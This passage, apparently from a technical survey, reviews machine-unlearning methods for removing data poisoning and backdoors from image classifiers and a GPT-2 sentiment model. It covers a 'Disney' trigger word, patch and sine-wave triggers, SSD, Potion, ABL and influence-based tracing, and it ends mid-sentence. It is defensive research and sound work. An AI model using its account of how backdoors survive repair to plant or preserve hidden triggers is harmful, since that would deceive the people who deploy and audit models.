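The two simplest methods, fine-tuning and gradient ascent, both came within five points of the retrained model's attack success but ended about three points below it on clean accuracy. Alternating between them kept more accuracy but left the trigger working twice as often. Fisher forgetting, which adds random noise to the weights according to an estimate of their importance, lost six points of accuracy and hardly affected the backdoor. MUDA, Seo and colleagues' own method, came closest to retraining on attack success and clean accuracy. The table does not include corrected accuracy, the share of triggered images that got their true label back.

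*MUBox* (2025) reports better results for SCRUB. Its backdoor test used 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a 4 × 4 patch and again assumed that the owner had found them all. Most of the methods, including SCRUB and Bad Teacher, cut attack success to a low level and kept clean accuracy high, but five failed. After L-CODEC, the model predicted class zero for every input, so attack success stayed near 100%. The other four, FCS, MSG, CT and NIU, were entries in a 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition and removed too little of the backdoor. Attack success was still 35% after FCS.

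Even retraining left an attack success rate of about 10% in that test, because *MUBox* counted patched images of aeroplanes as successful attacks. Methods that scored near 10% therefore did about as well as possible on this measure.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say why SCRUB did so much better in one of them. *MUBox* poisoned a tenth of the training data, and Wu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning removes some backdoors more easily at such high poisoning rates. *MUBox* also took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, while Seo and colleagues adjusted some settings and limited the retained data. That limit probably hurt EU-k most, because it has to rebuild whole layers from the small sample.

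### Why EU-k looks repaired on the alignment measure

The last column of the table measures internal features instead of answers. Seo and colleagues observe that a network represents unfamiliar images using features it learned for other images. Once it is trained on the unfamiliar images, it gives them features of their own. Unlearning should reverse this, so that the forget set's features again lie in the directions that the retain set uses.

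To calculate the alignment, collect the network's features for the forget set as the columns of a matrix Z. Then find the main directions of variation in the retain set's features and put them in the columns of a matrix U. The alignment is:

DA = ‖ZZᵀUUᵀ‖ / ‖ZZᵀ‖

UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the retained directions, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. DA is 1 if the forget set's features lie entirely in those directions and 0 if they are all at right angles to them. DA was 0.54 in the backdoored model, because the patched images had partly formed a group of their own, and 0.97 in the retrained model.

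EU-k had a DA of 0.94, but the trigger still worked on 58.39% of images. Seo and colleagues don't explain the gap. Judging by the formula, this may be because DA measures whether the features of patched images lie among those of clean images, but not whether they lie in the right class. For example, a network might have one feature direction for aeroplanes (the backdoor's target class), one for horses and one for the patch, with the retain set using only the first two. If the features of patched horses lie along the patch direction, DA is 0. If they lie along the horse direction, DA is 1 and the repair has worked. DA is also 1 if they lie along the aeroplane direction, although the backdoor is then fully intact.

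EU-k could easily produce the aeroplane case. Seo and colleagues retrained only the network's last block and final layer, using clean images, so nothing in that training would teach these layers a separate direction for the patch. The frozen earlier layers had still been trained on the poisoned images, and could give a patched horse features that the retrained layers treat as an aeroplane's. Comparing the features of patched horses with those of clean horses and clean aeroplanes would test this explanation.

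MUDA uses the alignment as a training goal, but adds a term that depends on the label. For each forgotten image, it sets the model's predicted probability for the forgotten class to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one and trains the model towards the result. For example, 90% aeroplane, 8% horse and 2% deer would become 80% horse and 20% deer. It alternates this with training on retained images. The extra term removes the ambiguity in the alignment measure if the true label has the next highest probability.

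### Poisoning tests with and without a trigger

Pawelczyk and colleagues (ICLR 2025, revised January 2026) found that none of the eight unlearning methods they tested matched retraining across their four attacks, even when given every poisoned sample. The methods were fine-tuning, noisy fine-tuning, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, EU-k, CF-k, SCRUB and the weight-shrinking method SSD. Only one of the attacks used a trigger.

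| Attack | Model and data | Effect of the poison | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | one chosen test image gets a wrong label | none |
| Indiscriminate | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | accuracy falls on the whole test set | none |
| Gaussian | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10; GPT-2, film reviews | almost no effect on answers, but a trace in the weights | none |
| Backdoor | GPT-2, film reviews | reviews that contain a certain word get a wrong label | the word "Disney" |

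Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned about 1.5% of the training data in their main tests, and up to 2.5% in some others. Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the original training computation. The limit was therefore 10 epochs (passes over the data) for the ResNet-18, which had trained for 100 epochs, and one for GPT-2, which had trained for 10 epochs on 25,000 IMDb film reviews. They also tried smaller budgets, and averaged most results over eight runs for images and five for text.

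In the backdoor attack, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave false labels to all 355 training reviews that contained "Disney" and tested the model on 58 other reviews containing the word. None of the six unlearning methods tested removed the backdoor. EU-k left a model with 0% accuracy on ordinary reviews, which the researchers attributed to the new final layers destroying GPT-2's ability to generate text, so its failure is weak evidence about the trigger. The test covered only one trigger word and one small model, a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. It did not include SCRUB or SSD, and each of the 58 test reviews counts for 1.7 percentage points.

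The **targeted attack** makes faint changes to 750 training images so that training on them also pushes the model towards the wrong label for one particular test image. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried it on 100 test images and it worked for only about 30, so they could check whether unlearning reversed the attack only on those. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect but lowered test accuracy by well over ten points. Fine-tuning, EU-k and CF-k removed little or none of it.

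**Indiscriminate poisoning** was easier to undo. With 1,250 poisoned images, the ResNet-18 had a test accuracy of 69.62%, and ten epochs of fine-tuning raised it to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. SCRUB raised it to 84.15%, so the paper's figures don't support its description of SCRUB as a complete failure against this attack. NegGrad+ and gradient ascent left the model no more accurate than random guessing.

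EU-k and CF-k also left the model worse than before unlearning. With 750 poisoned images, ten epochs of EU-k lowered accuracy from 81.67% to 49.90%. Accuracy was up from 29.31% after two epochs and still rising, so the new layers had probably not finished training. A longer run might have given a different result, but would have saved less computation.

### The Gaussian poisoning test

The **Gaussian attack** is meant to detect leftover traces of training data, not to make a model misbehave. Pawelczyk and colleagues add random noise ξ to a training image x and keep its correct label. The noise for each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ε², which they set to 0.32 for CIFAR-10. For text, they add the noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words. The noise has no consistent pattern to learn, but it leaves a trace because it enters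 the calculations that update the weights.

To look for the trace, an examiner needs the original image x, the noise ξ and the model. The examiner computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of x, and then:

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

Here ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of g and ξ, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the noise had no influence on the model, I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean moves away from zero if the model still depends on the noise.

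In one ResNet-18 with 750 noisy images, the mean was 0.346 away from zero before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy fine-tuning. An average of 750 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.037, so the remaining shift is more than six standard errors and can't plausibly be chance. Single images are much harder to judge. If the examiner allows 1% false alarms and the mean has shifted by μ, the detection rate is:

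1 − Φ(2.33 − μ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives 2.4% before unlearning and 1.8% afterwards, compared with 1% for a model without any trace.

Pawelczyk and colleagues use this detection rate as their main measure. For a ResNet-18 with 1.5% of its training data poisoned, they found:

| Method | Test accuracy | Noisy images detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 89.9% | 1.0% (expected) |
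| Fine-tuning | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CF-k | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EU-k | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 87.3% | 1.5% |

The rate without any unlearning was 2.8%, so fine-tuning left the trace untouched. Noisy fine-tuning removed the most, but not all of it. Most of the methods passed a standard membership test, but that test could barely recognise training images even before unlearning, so passing it meant little. The trace in GPT-2 was faint even before unlearning, when the test detected only 11.9% of the noisy reviews at a false-alarm rate of 10%. This made it hard to tell good methods from bad ones.

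These results matter less to a backdoor defender than the paper's title suggests. Random noise that leaves a trace in the model hasn't been fully deleted, but a defender needs to stop misclassification, and the trace doesn't cause any. A patch on an image is also a very different kind of poison from the paper's. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found SSD at least partly successful against patch triggers, and suggest that their own attacks are more adversarial.

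### Why training on clean data can miss the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures and tested both on simple models where they could calculate the right answer. The first is that poison moves the weights further than ordinary data does, so removing it takes more steps than the budget allows. In a logistic regression trained on ResNet-18 features, removing up to 384 poisoned samples changed the weights much more than removing the same number of random clean ones. In a separate linear regression, they needed 3,200 clean samples to match the shift from 1,000 poisoned ones.

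The other explanation is that fine-tuning on clean data moves the weights in a direction that brings them little closer to the retrained model. Let v be the change in weights that would turn the poisoned model into the retrained one, and let g be the gradient of the loss on clean data. A small fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg, and its progress towards the retrained model is proportional to −⟨g, v⟩. If g and v are at right angles, the step makes no progress, and more steps in the same direction don't help. In the linear regression, g and v were nearly at right angles for poisoned samples. The toy classifier is the extreme case, since v changes c but fine-tuning on clean data never does.

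This would explain why fine-tuning had no effect on the Gaussian trace, and it implies that a method has to use the poisoned samples themselves. It can't fully explain image backdoors, because fine-tuning on a small clean sample cut attack success from 99.52% to 11.53% in Seo and colleagues' test. The results of fine-tuning also varied widely across the attacks that Zhu and colleagues tried, perhaps because some triggers share far more weights with ordinary images than others.

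### Why gradient ascent damages the model

Gradient ascent on the poisoned samples can also raise the model's error on the data it should retain. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, trace this problem to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set, for example when they have features in common. They tested ascent, with and without descent on the retain set, on CIFAR-10 classifiers and compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either left the model close to the original or broke it. When the forget set was ten random images, some runs appeared to succeed, but only with the right step size and stopping time, which a defender couldn't have identified without the retrained models.

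For a random set of correctly labelled images, ascent aims at the wrong target. A model that has never seen these images should do as well on them as on any test images. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that for a forget set of size |F|, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on the two differs by ε or more is at most:

2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

With 1,000 forgotten images, the probability of a gap of five points or more is at most 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on those images towards zero therefore makes the model less like the retrained one.

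Adding descent on the retain set doesn't always help. Take a model with one weight w, in which every sample has the same feature and the loss on each is e^(−w). Training also adds a penalty of (λ/2)w² to keep the weight small. The original and retrained models then minimise the same function, because removing some identical samples doesn't change the average:

e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

With λ = 0.1, the best weight is about 1.75 in both cases, so no unlearning is needed. Subtracting the forget set's average loss from the retain set's cancels the two losses and leaves only the penalty, so w goes to zero and the model loses everything it had learned. Every step towards zero moves the model further from the retrained one, so stopping early only limits the damage.

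Further training may not repair it either. In another example, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use 14 points in four clusters and try to make a small non-linear model forget two of the four points in one cluster. A model retrained without those two gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. In unlearning, ascent on the forgotten points cancels descent on the two left in that cluster, because the points are identical. The model settles on a different boundary that gets only 10 right, and ordinary fine-tuning can leave it there.

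The forget sets in these experiments were random images or images with a strong influence on the model, not poisoned ones. Ascent should work better on images with a trigger and a false label. The retrained model would not predict the false labels, so raising the loss on them moves the model toward the retrained one, at least at first. In the toy classifier, a patched horse shares the horse feature with clean horses, and lowering the aeroplane score for horses does no harm.

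If an attack instead patches only real aeroplanes and leaves their labels correct, each ascent step lowers a, the weight that identifies aeroplanes, by as much as c. The published results fit this pattern, although the set-ups also differ in other ways. Gradient ascent lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points against Seo and colleagues' falsely labelled backdoor images. It ended almost 28 points below retraining against Pawelczyk and colleagues' noisy images, which kept their correct labels.

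## Unlearning when only some poisoned samples are found

A defender who inspects only part of a training set will miss some of the poisoned samples. The missed samples stay in the retain set with their false labels, and fine-tuning, NegGrad+, SCRUB and Bad Teacher all train on that set. Goel and colleagues (2024) measured how repairs change with α, the fraction of poisoned samples identified, from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

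The white patch was on 500 training images (1%) in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At α = 0.1, the forget set held 50 of these images and the other 450 stayed in the retain set. The classifiers were a small ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a much larger WideResNet-28x10 for CIFAR-100. A second test used no trigger and instead swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, which made 5,000 wrong labels. The same was done with maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100.

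### Why retraining fails when some poison remains

Retraining without the forget set didn't improve corrected accuracy on patched images when the defender had found less than 80% of the poison. Finding 80% (α = 0.8) was still not enough to remove the backdoor, although only 100 of the 500 patched images remained among the 49,600 training images (0.2%). The trends were similar with 100 or 1,000 patched images instead of 500.

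So few images are enough to create the backdoor because nothing in the rest of the data contradicts them. Every patched image in the retain set has the label "aeroplane", whether 450 of them remain or 50. In the toy classifier, only patched images change the patch weight c, and they all increase it. Fewer images increase it more slowly, but Goel and colleagues trained the network on each image about 41 times, which was evidently enough. The backdoor should fail to form only when the patched images' effect is too weak to overcome weight decay or too slow to create the backdoor before training ends.

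Some backdoor attacks need very few poisoned images. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of nearly 100% with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Two strong attacks, Trojan and Dynamic, could succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images. If a defender facing such an attack removed 450 of 500 poisoned images and retrained, the remaining 50 could be enough to create the same backdoor again.

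Removing only some of the mislabelled images helps more when they have no trigger, because correctly labelled images of the same class counteract the rest. Half of the 5,000 cats in the altered CIFAR-10 had the label "dog". If the defender finds and removes half of these, 1,250 wrong labels remain against 2,500 right ones, so the share of wrong labels among cats falls from 50% to 33%. Retraining improved steadily as the identified fraction rose. With the patch, however many poisoned images the defender removes, all the remaining patched images still have the label "aeroplane".

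Retraining is then no longer the gold standard for repair, because a method that imitated it perfectly at α = 0.5 would also reproduce the backdoor. Fine-tuning and SCRUB had this problem in Goel and colleagues' tests because they keep training on the undiscovered poison. Bad Teacher preserves the backdoor more directly, since it copies the original model's answers on the retain set, including "aeroplane" for the undiscovered images. To do better than retraining, a method has to use the found samples to identify what they share with the undiscovered ones.

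### Selective synaptic dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) changes the weights directly without further training, so the undiscovered poisoned samples cannot reintroduce the backdoor. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup designed it for privacy requests. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023), they tested it on forgetting whole classes, parts of classes and 100 random images, but not on removing backdoors.

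The method first estimates how much each weight θᵢ matters to a set of samples S:

I(S, i) = average over S of (∂ℓ/∂θᵢ)²

Here ℓ is again the loss −log p on one sample. A weight's importance is large if small changes to it strongly affect the model's answers on those samples. These values are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. SSD computes them for the forget set F and for the whole training set D. The owner can do the calculation for D once, after training, and then delete the data.

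Setting every weight that matters to the forget set to zero would wreck the model, because nearly all weights matter to it a little. SSD therefore selects only the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the data as a whole:

I(F, i) > τ · I(D, i)

The defender chooses the threshold τ. SSD then shrinks each selected weight according to how far the two importances differ:

θᵢ ← βθᵢ, where β = min(λ · I(D, i) / I(F, i), 1)

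The setting λ controls how strongly weights shrink, and the minimum prevents any weight from growing. With λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important to the forget set as to all the data shrinks to a fiftieth of its value.

Suppose τ is 10 and λ is 1, and the model has these three weights:

| Weight | Old value | Importance on F | Importance on D | Ratio | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
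| Detects the patch | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Detects pale corners | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.10 |
| Detects horses | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 2.0 |

SSD almost eliminates the patch weight and leaves the horse weight unchanged. It also cuts the weight for pale corners by 93%. This can damage the model, because that weight responds to the patch but also helps with ordinary pictures of snow or bright sky.

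The ratio of 100 for the patch weight follows from the amount of poison. In the toy classifier, clean images give this weight no gradient, so its importance over the whole training set comes only from the poisoned images:

I(D, i) = (|P| / |D|) · I(P, i) = 0.01 · I(P, i)

If the found samples are typical of the poison, I(F, i) is about the same as I(P, i), and the ratio is about 100 whether the defender has found 50 patched images or all 500. This is a good reason to expect SSD to work with a small forget set.

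In Goel and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SSD was the only method that restored the true labels of patched images when the defender had found only a tenth of the poison. But averaged over the fractions of poison identified, it lowered clean accuracy by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100. The results also depended heavily on the settings τ and λ. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result and kept the one with the best score.

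SSD never beat the original model on the confused labels, whatever fraction of the mislabeled samples was identified. Goel and colleagues suspected that the backdoor depends on a few weights while the confusion is spread over many. To check this, they divided each weight's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set. A few weights in the backdoored model had ratios as high as about 800, while no ratio reached 200 in the model with confused labels.

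This makes sense because a cat labelled "dog" has the same features as any other cat, and shrinking the weights for those features would make the model worse at recognising cats. Schoepf and Foster add that a network has to memorise each of these wrong labels separately. The found samples therefore share no feature whose removal would also correct the undiscovered ones.

### Potion's changes to SSD

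Potion selects and shrinks weights the same way SSD does, but it estimates importance differently and chooses the threshold with a new search. Schoepf and Foster suspected that most of SSD's damage comes from errors in the importance estimates, which matter most when the estimate for the whole training set is close to zero. For example, a useful weight might have an importance of 0.010 on the forget set and 0.002 on the whole training set. The ratio is 5, so a threshold of 10 leaves the weight unchanged. If the training-set importance is wrongly estimated as 0.0002, the ratio becomes 50 and SSD shrinks the weight to a fiftieth of its value.

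Potion builds on a variant called Loss-Free SSD, which needs no labels. The variant measures how strongly each weight affects the length ‖f(x)‖ of the model's output, treated as a vector with one number for each class. It takes the gradient of the squared length, while Potion takes the gradient of the length itself:

Ω(S, i) = average over S of |∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θᵢ|

By the chain rule, the gradient of ‖f‖² is 2‖f‖ times the gradient of ‖f‖, so squaring the norm multiplies each sample's contribution by twice its output norm. Samples with large output norms then dominate the average, and the importances vary more. In a simulation with random outputs, Schoepf and Foster found fewer extreme values without the square.

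The new search starts with a threshold so high that few weights change, then lowers it in small steps. After each step, Potion checks how many images in the forget set still get their recorded label. It stops when this number has fallen to 20% of its original value.

The search doesn't aim for zero because about a tenth of the patched CIFAR-10 images really are aeroplanes. A perfect repair leaves their labels unchanged, and only damage to the model would change them. The selection rule that Goel and colleagues used rewards every changed label, and Schoepf and Foster suspect that this caused some of SSD's large accuracy losses. Potion also ignores accuracy on the retain set. A successful repair lowers it, because the model stops giving the undiscovered poison its false labels, and this drop looks just like damage.

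The 20% rule can leave part of the backdoor in place. Suppose the forget set has 100 patched images and the old model labels all of them as aeroplanes. The search can stop when 20 still have that label. If those 20 include the set's only ten real aeroplanes, the trigger still works on the other ten, which are 11% of the 90 images that don't show aeroplanes.

Schoepf and Foster repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 and 1,000 patched images, and added a case in which the defender has found only one patched image. They report "poison healed", the corrected accuracy as a percentage of what a model retrained without any poison achieves.

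| Method | Poison healed, α from 0.1 to 1.0 | Change in clean accuracy | Poison healed, one sample found | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without the found samples | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% | +0.11 |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% | 0 |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.52% | −3.76 | 18.24% | 0 |
| Loss-Free SSD with Potion's search | 92.49% | −2.62 | 60.60% | −5.94 |
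| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% | −1.34 |

The poisoned model scores 18.24% before any repair, partly because patched aeroplanes already count as healed. From that starting point, Potion closed 92% of the gap to a clean model, SSD 80% and retraining 27%. Retraining's average score on the original scale falls to about 34% without the trials in which the defender had found all the poison, where retraining healed 99.99%. SSD's accuracy loss is smaller here than the 8.94 points above because this figure is an average over both datasets and all three amounts of poison.

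The table also shows how much each change contributes. The new search alone raised SSD's score by 4.1 points and cut its accuracy loss by a third. Replacing Fisher importance with the loss-free measure, which predates Potion, gave the largest gain in healing, 5.0 points. Dropping the square added only another 1.2 points but nearly halved the remaining accuracy loss.

With only one sample, accuracy on the forget set is either 100% or 0%, so the stopping rule ends the search as soon as the model's prediction for that image changes, even if the trigger still works on many others. This probably explains why the result depended so much on the size of the search steps. Potion healed 50.07% with steps of 1%, 68.01% with steps of 10% and 80.64% when each step doubled the search value. Large steps overshoot the stopping point, which helped in this case.

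Schoepf and Foster then applied Potion with the same settings to a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier. They used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Imagenette, a subset with ten. They tested the fixed patch, a patch placed in a random corner, and a faint sine wave over the whole picture.

| Data and trigger | Healed, no repair | Healed, retraining | Healed, Potion | Potion's change in clean accuracy |
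|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 12.64% | 25.82% | 97.28% | −0.51 |
| Imagenette, moving patch | 56.33% | 65.43% | 97.67% | −1.55 |
| Imagenette, sine wave | 14.25% | 26.15% | 80.78% | −2.13 |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 11.02% | 39.80% | 70.83% | −0.36 |
| ImageNet, moving patch | 53.81% | 70.60% | 96.87% | −0.47 |
| ImageNet, sine wave | 43.93% | 65.11% | 68.00% | −0.71 |

The sine wave was the hardest trigger to remove. On ImageNet, Potion healed only three points more than retraining, which hardly works in this setting. SSD with Potion's search healed 75.74% there but lost 6.20 points of clean accuracy. Schoepf and Foster suggest that a wave over the whole picture is more entangled with the picture's content than a separate patch is, so the weights that detect it are harder to isolate.

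They also suggest that ImageNet is harder because a repaired model has to choose the true label from 1,000 classes. That can't be the whole explanation, since Potion healed 96.87% with the moving patch on the same dataset. This score is high partly because the backdoor was weaker, as the model scored 53.81% without any repair. But Potion also closed 93% of the remaining gap to 100% for the moving patch, compared with 67% for the fixed one.

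Single samples were less useful for these triggers. With one sine-wave image from Imagenette, Potion healed 23.61%, nine percentage points more than no repair. No method had any effect with one moving-patch image, which shows the patch in only one corner. A method would have to generalize from that corner to the other three.

### Newer methods for small or missing forget sets

The method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, called RELOAD, repairs a model in three stages. It takes one gradient ascent step against the forget set, gives a selected share of the weights new random values and then fine-tunes on the retain set. RELOAD doesn't need the forget set itself, because it can infer that set's gradient from one saved at the end of training:

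∇L(F) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(D − F)

Here L is the summed loss, so the gradient for the whole training set is the sum of the gradients for its two parts. In a test with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, RELOAD reached high corrected accuracy even when the defender had found only ten of them.

This is surprising, because the fine-tuning stage trains on the 90 undiscovered images until it converges, which should plant the backdoor again. Bad Teacher also beat RELOAD on CIFAR-100, although Goel and colleagues had earlier found that Bad Teacher repaired poisoned models poorly on both datasets. Until someone explains these differences with an independent test, RELOAD's results are weaker evidence than SSD's and Potion's that a small forget set is enough.

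A defender who no longer has the training data can't identify any poisoned training samples. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) replace the forget set with a small proxy set of other samples with the same kind of corruption. Their method, CUTS, is based on task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts the changes in a model's weights that come from learning a task. CUTS treats the clean data and the corruption as separate tasks and uses the proxy set to find and remove the corruption. To collect a proxy set for a backdoor, the defender must know the trigger or catch some inputs that contain it.

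### Using learning speed to find poison

A defender with a small forget set can try to enlarge it, for example by using SSD. Goel and colleagues found that a model repaired with SSD also gave the poisoned training images their true labels. A defender could therefore run the repaired model on the whole training set and flag every image whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction. This would also flag ordinary images that the model gets wrong, and SSD's accuracy losses would add to their number.

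No method can guarantee success. Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory suggesting that finding the remaining poison may be impossible when the forget set is small, the samples have many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to detect. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and in the main tests the defender had at most 500 examples of the poison.

**Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL)** needs no known poisoned samples, but the defender has to control training. It relies on networks learning a trigger faster than they learn ordinary objects. Li and colleagues tested nine attacks that each poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, and in every case the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. In six of the nine, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

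Simply removing the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss early in training, and many clean images have a low one later. ABL separates them by changing the training objective for each sample to:

minimise sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5

Training lowers a sample's loss while it is above 0.5 and raises it when it is below. Clean samples tend to stay near 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the recorded label. The loss on poisoned samples falls so quickly that it drops below this level anyway. At the end of this stage, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and trains the model with a second objective:

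minimise L(rest) − L(isolated)

This method combines gradient descent on most of the data with gradient ascent on the suspected samples, as NegGrad+ does. In CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the isolated set has 500 images and there are 5,000 poisoned images, so at most 10% of the poisoned images are identified. At least 4,500 remain in the rest of the data, and the model keeps learning the backdoor from them.

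The method can still work because each term is an average over its own set. In the toy classifier, the 4,500 remaining poisoned images make up 9% of the images that were not isolated, so they push the patch weight up with a strength of 0.09. If all the isolated images carry the patch, they push it down with a strength of 1, about 11 times as much. Li and colleagues found that isolating 1% of the training data was enough even when half of it was poisoned. In that case, the same calculation gives an upward push of 0.49, about half the downward push.

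When the attacker poisons few images, a much larger share of the images ABL isolates is clean. If only 100 of 50,000 images are poisoned, at least 400 of the 500 isolated images must be clean, and ABL will unlearn those too. Its unbounded gradient ascent can also damage the model. Li and colleagues tested ABL against ten attacks and reported almost unchanged clean accuracy and attack success close to random guessing. But in later tests by Zhu and colleagues, two of ten attacks still had success rates above 90% after ABL.

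### Tracing poison from one wrong answer

A defender often learns about a backdoor from a mistake, such as an access system that lets in a stranger. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one such test image and trace the training samples responsible for it. They use influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training sample had counted for more. For a training sample z and a test image z′ with its wrong label, the score is:

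influence = ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With this choice of sign, a high score means the training sample helped produce the wrong answer.

These scores are unreliable in deep networks. EK-FAC, a leading way of computing them, found 67.1% of the patched images in a CIFAR-10 test, but only 2.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Δ-Influence gives the test image a random label and blurs it, rotates it or alters its colours, then measures how each score changes. The scores of poisoned samples drop under almost every alteration, while those of clean samples usually change little or in no consistent direction. The method therefore flags only samples whose scores drop sharply under nearly all the alterations.

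Both kinds of change are necessary. With new labels alone, the method found 97.5% of the patched images, but only 4.0% of the flagged images were poisoned. Clean aeroplane images also support the answer "aeroplane", so they may lose influence when the label changes. With image changes alone, the method found 68.9% of the poisoned images, and 14.4% of the flagged images were poisoned. The full method did better on both measures, as the first row below shows.

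| Attack on CIFAR-10 (500 poisoned images) | Poison found | Flagged images that were poisoned | Clean images flagged, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,300 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 100% | 13.3% | 3,300 |
| Witches' Brew, aimed at one test image | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,800 |

Retraining without the flagged images brought attack success below 5% for all three attacks, and did the same on CIFAR-100. The best competing detectors achieved this result in three of the six cases. The faint pattern was the strictest test, because the defender has to remove nearly all of the samples poisoned with it. Li and colleagues recommend using it instead of the white patch as a benchmark for partial identification.

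The fraction of poisoned samples found can be a poor predictor of how well removing them works. In the Witches' Brew attack, removing the 19.4% that the method found, along with the clean images it wrongly flagged, reduced attack success to zero, while removing the other 80.6% left it at 100%. A few samples caused nearly all of the attack's effect, so removing a random fifth of the poisoned samples would probably have helped much less.

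Starting from a known poisoned training sample instead of a misclassified test image gave inconsistent results. Against Witches' Brew, it found only 8.4% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and left the attack fully effective, but on CIFAR-100 it found 84.0% and removed the attack. A defender who has a small forget set but no misclassified test image therefore can't rely on this method to find more of the poison.

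### Clean samples wrongly flagged as poison

In the CIFAR tests, most of the samples that Δ-Influence flagged were clean. Li and colleagues passed the flagged samples to five unlearning methods. Retraining and fine-tuning on the remaining data removed the backdoors and kept clean accuracy high. SSD and SCRUB also removed them but greatly reduced accuracy, and Bad Teacher failed to remove them. Fine-tuning had failed in Goel and colleagues' tests, but it presumably worked here because so little effective poison was left in the remaining data.

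SSD's loss of accuracy follows from its formula. If a share q of the forget set is really poisoned, and clean images give the patch weight no gradient, the importance ratio for that weight falls from |D|/|P| to:

q · |D| / |P|

With 1% poisoning and q = 0.176, the ratio is 17.6 instead of 100. The defender must then lower the threshold to catch the patch weight, which also catches more of the weights needed for ordinary images. SCRUB has a simpler problem, which is that its forget passes push the model away from correct answers on the clean images.

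Potion's stopping rule would make matters worse on such a forget set. About 82% of the images would be clean, and the old model would label nearly all of them correctly. The search would continue until the model predicted the recorded labels for only 20% of the forget set, so it would have to misclassify most of the clean images. A defender could raise the stopping level to allow for the clean images, but would need a good estimate of their number.

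The two approaches therefore need different detectors. SSD and Potion can work with a tenth of the poisoned images, but the forget set must contain few clean ones, so a defender using them should flag only the most certain cases. For retraining and fine-tuning, the defender should flag anything suspicious, because these methods need nearly all the poison removed but can work despite many false alarms. In the CIFAR-10 patch test, the 2,300 wrongly flagged images were less than 5% of the clean data, and removing them did little harm.

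Retraining does produce a less accurate model when a detector flags too many clean images. Li and colleagues also poisoned 10% of Imagenette with a patch and compared two detectors that each found at least 99% of the poisoned images. EK-FAC flagged about 3.5 clean images for every poisoned one, so roughly 35% of the training set was clean images flagged by mistake, and the retrained model had a clean accuracy of 68.7%. Δ-Influence flagged about one clean image for every poisoned one, and clean accuracy was 79.7%. When Δ-Influence was given five misclassified test images instead of one, it flagged one clean image for every two poisoned ones, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

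## Recovering the trigger and unlearning it with clean data

A defender who has only a model and some clean images has no forget set and no misclassified input to trace back to the training data. But the trigger still works on the model, so the defender can search for a change to the input that sets off the backdoor. The defender then applies this change to clean images and trains the model to give their true labels. In the toy classifier, training on a horse with the recovered patch and the label "horse" lowers the patch weight c. Training on a correctly labelled aeroplane with the same patch raises c if c has fallen too far, so this method has a natural end point, which gradient ascent lacks.

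### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch

Making a model classify every kind of image as an aeroplane normally requires a large change to each image. If the model has a backdoor with "aeroplane" as its target label, a change the size of the trigger is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) uses this difference to find both the target label and the trigger.

A candidate trigger has a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original picture. Stamping it on an image x produces:

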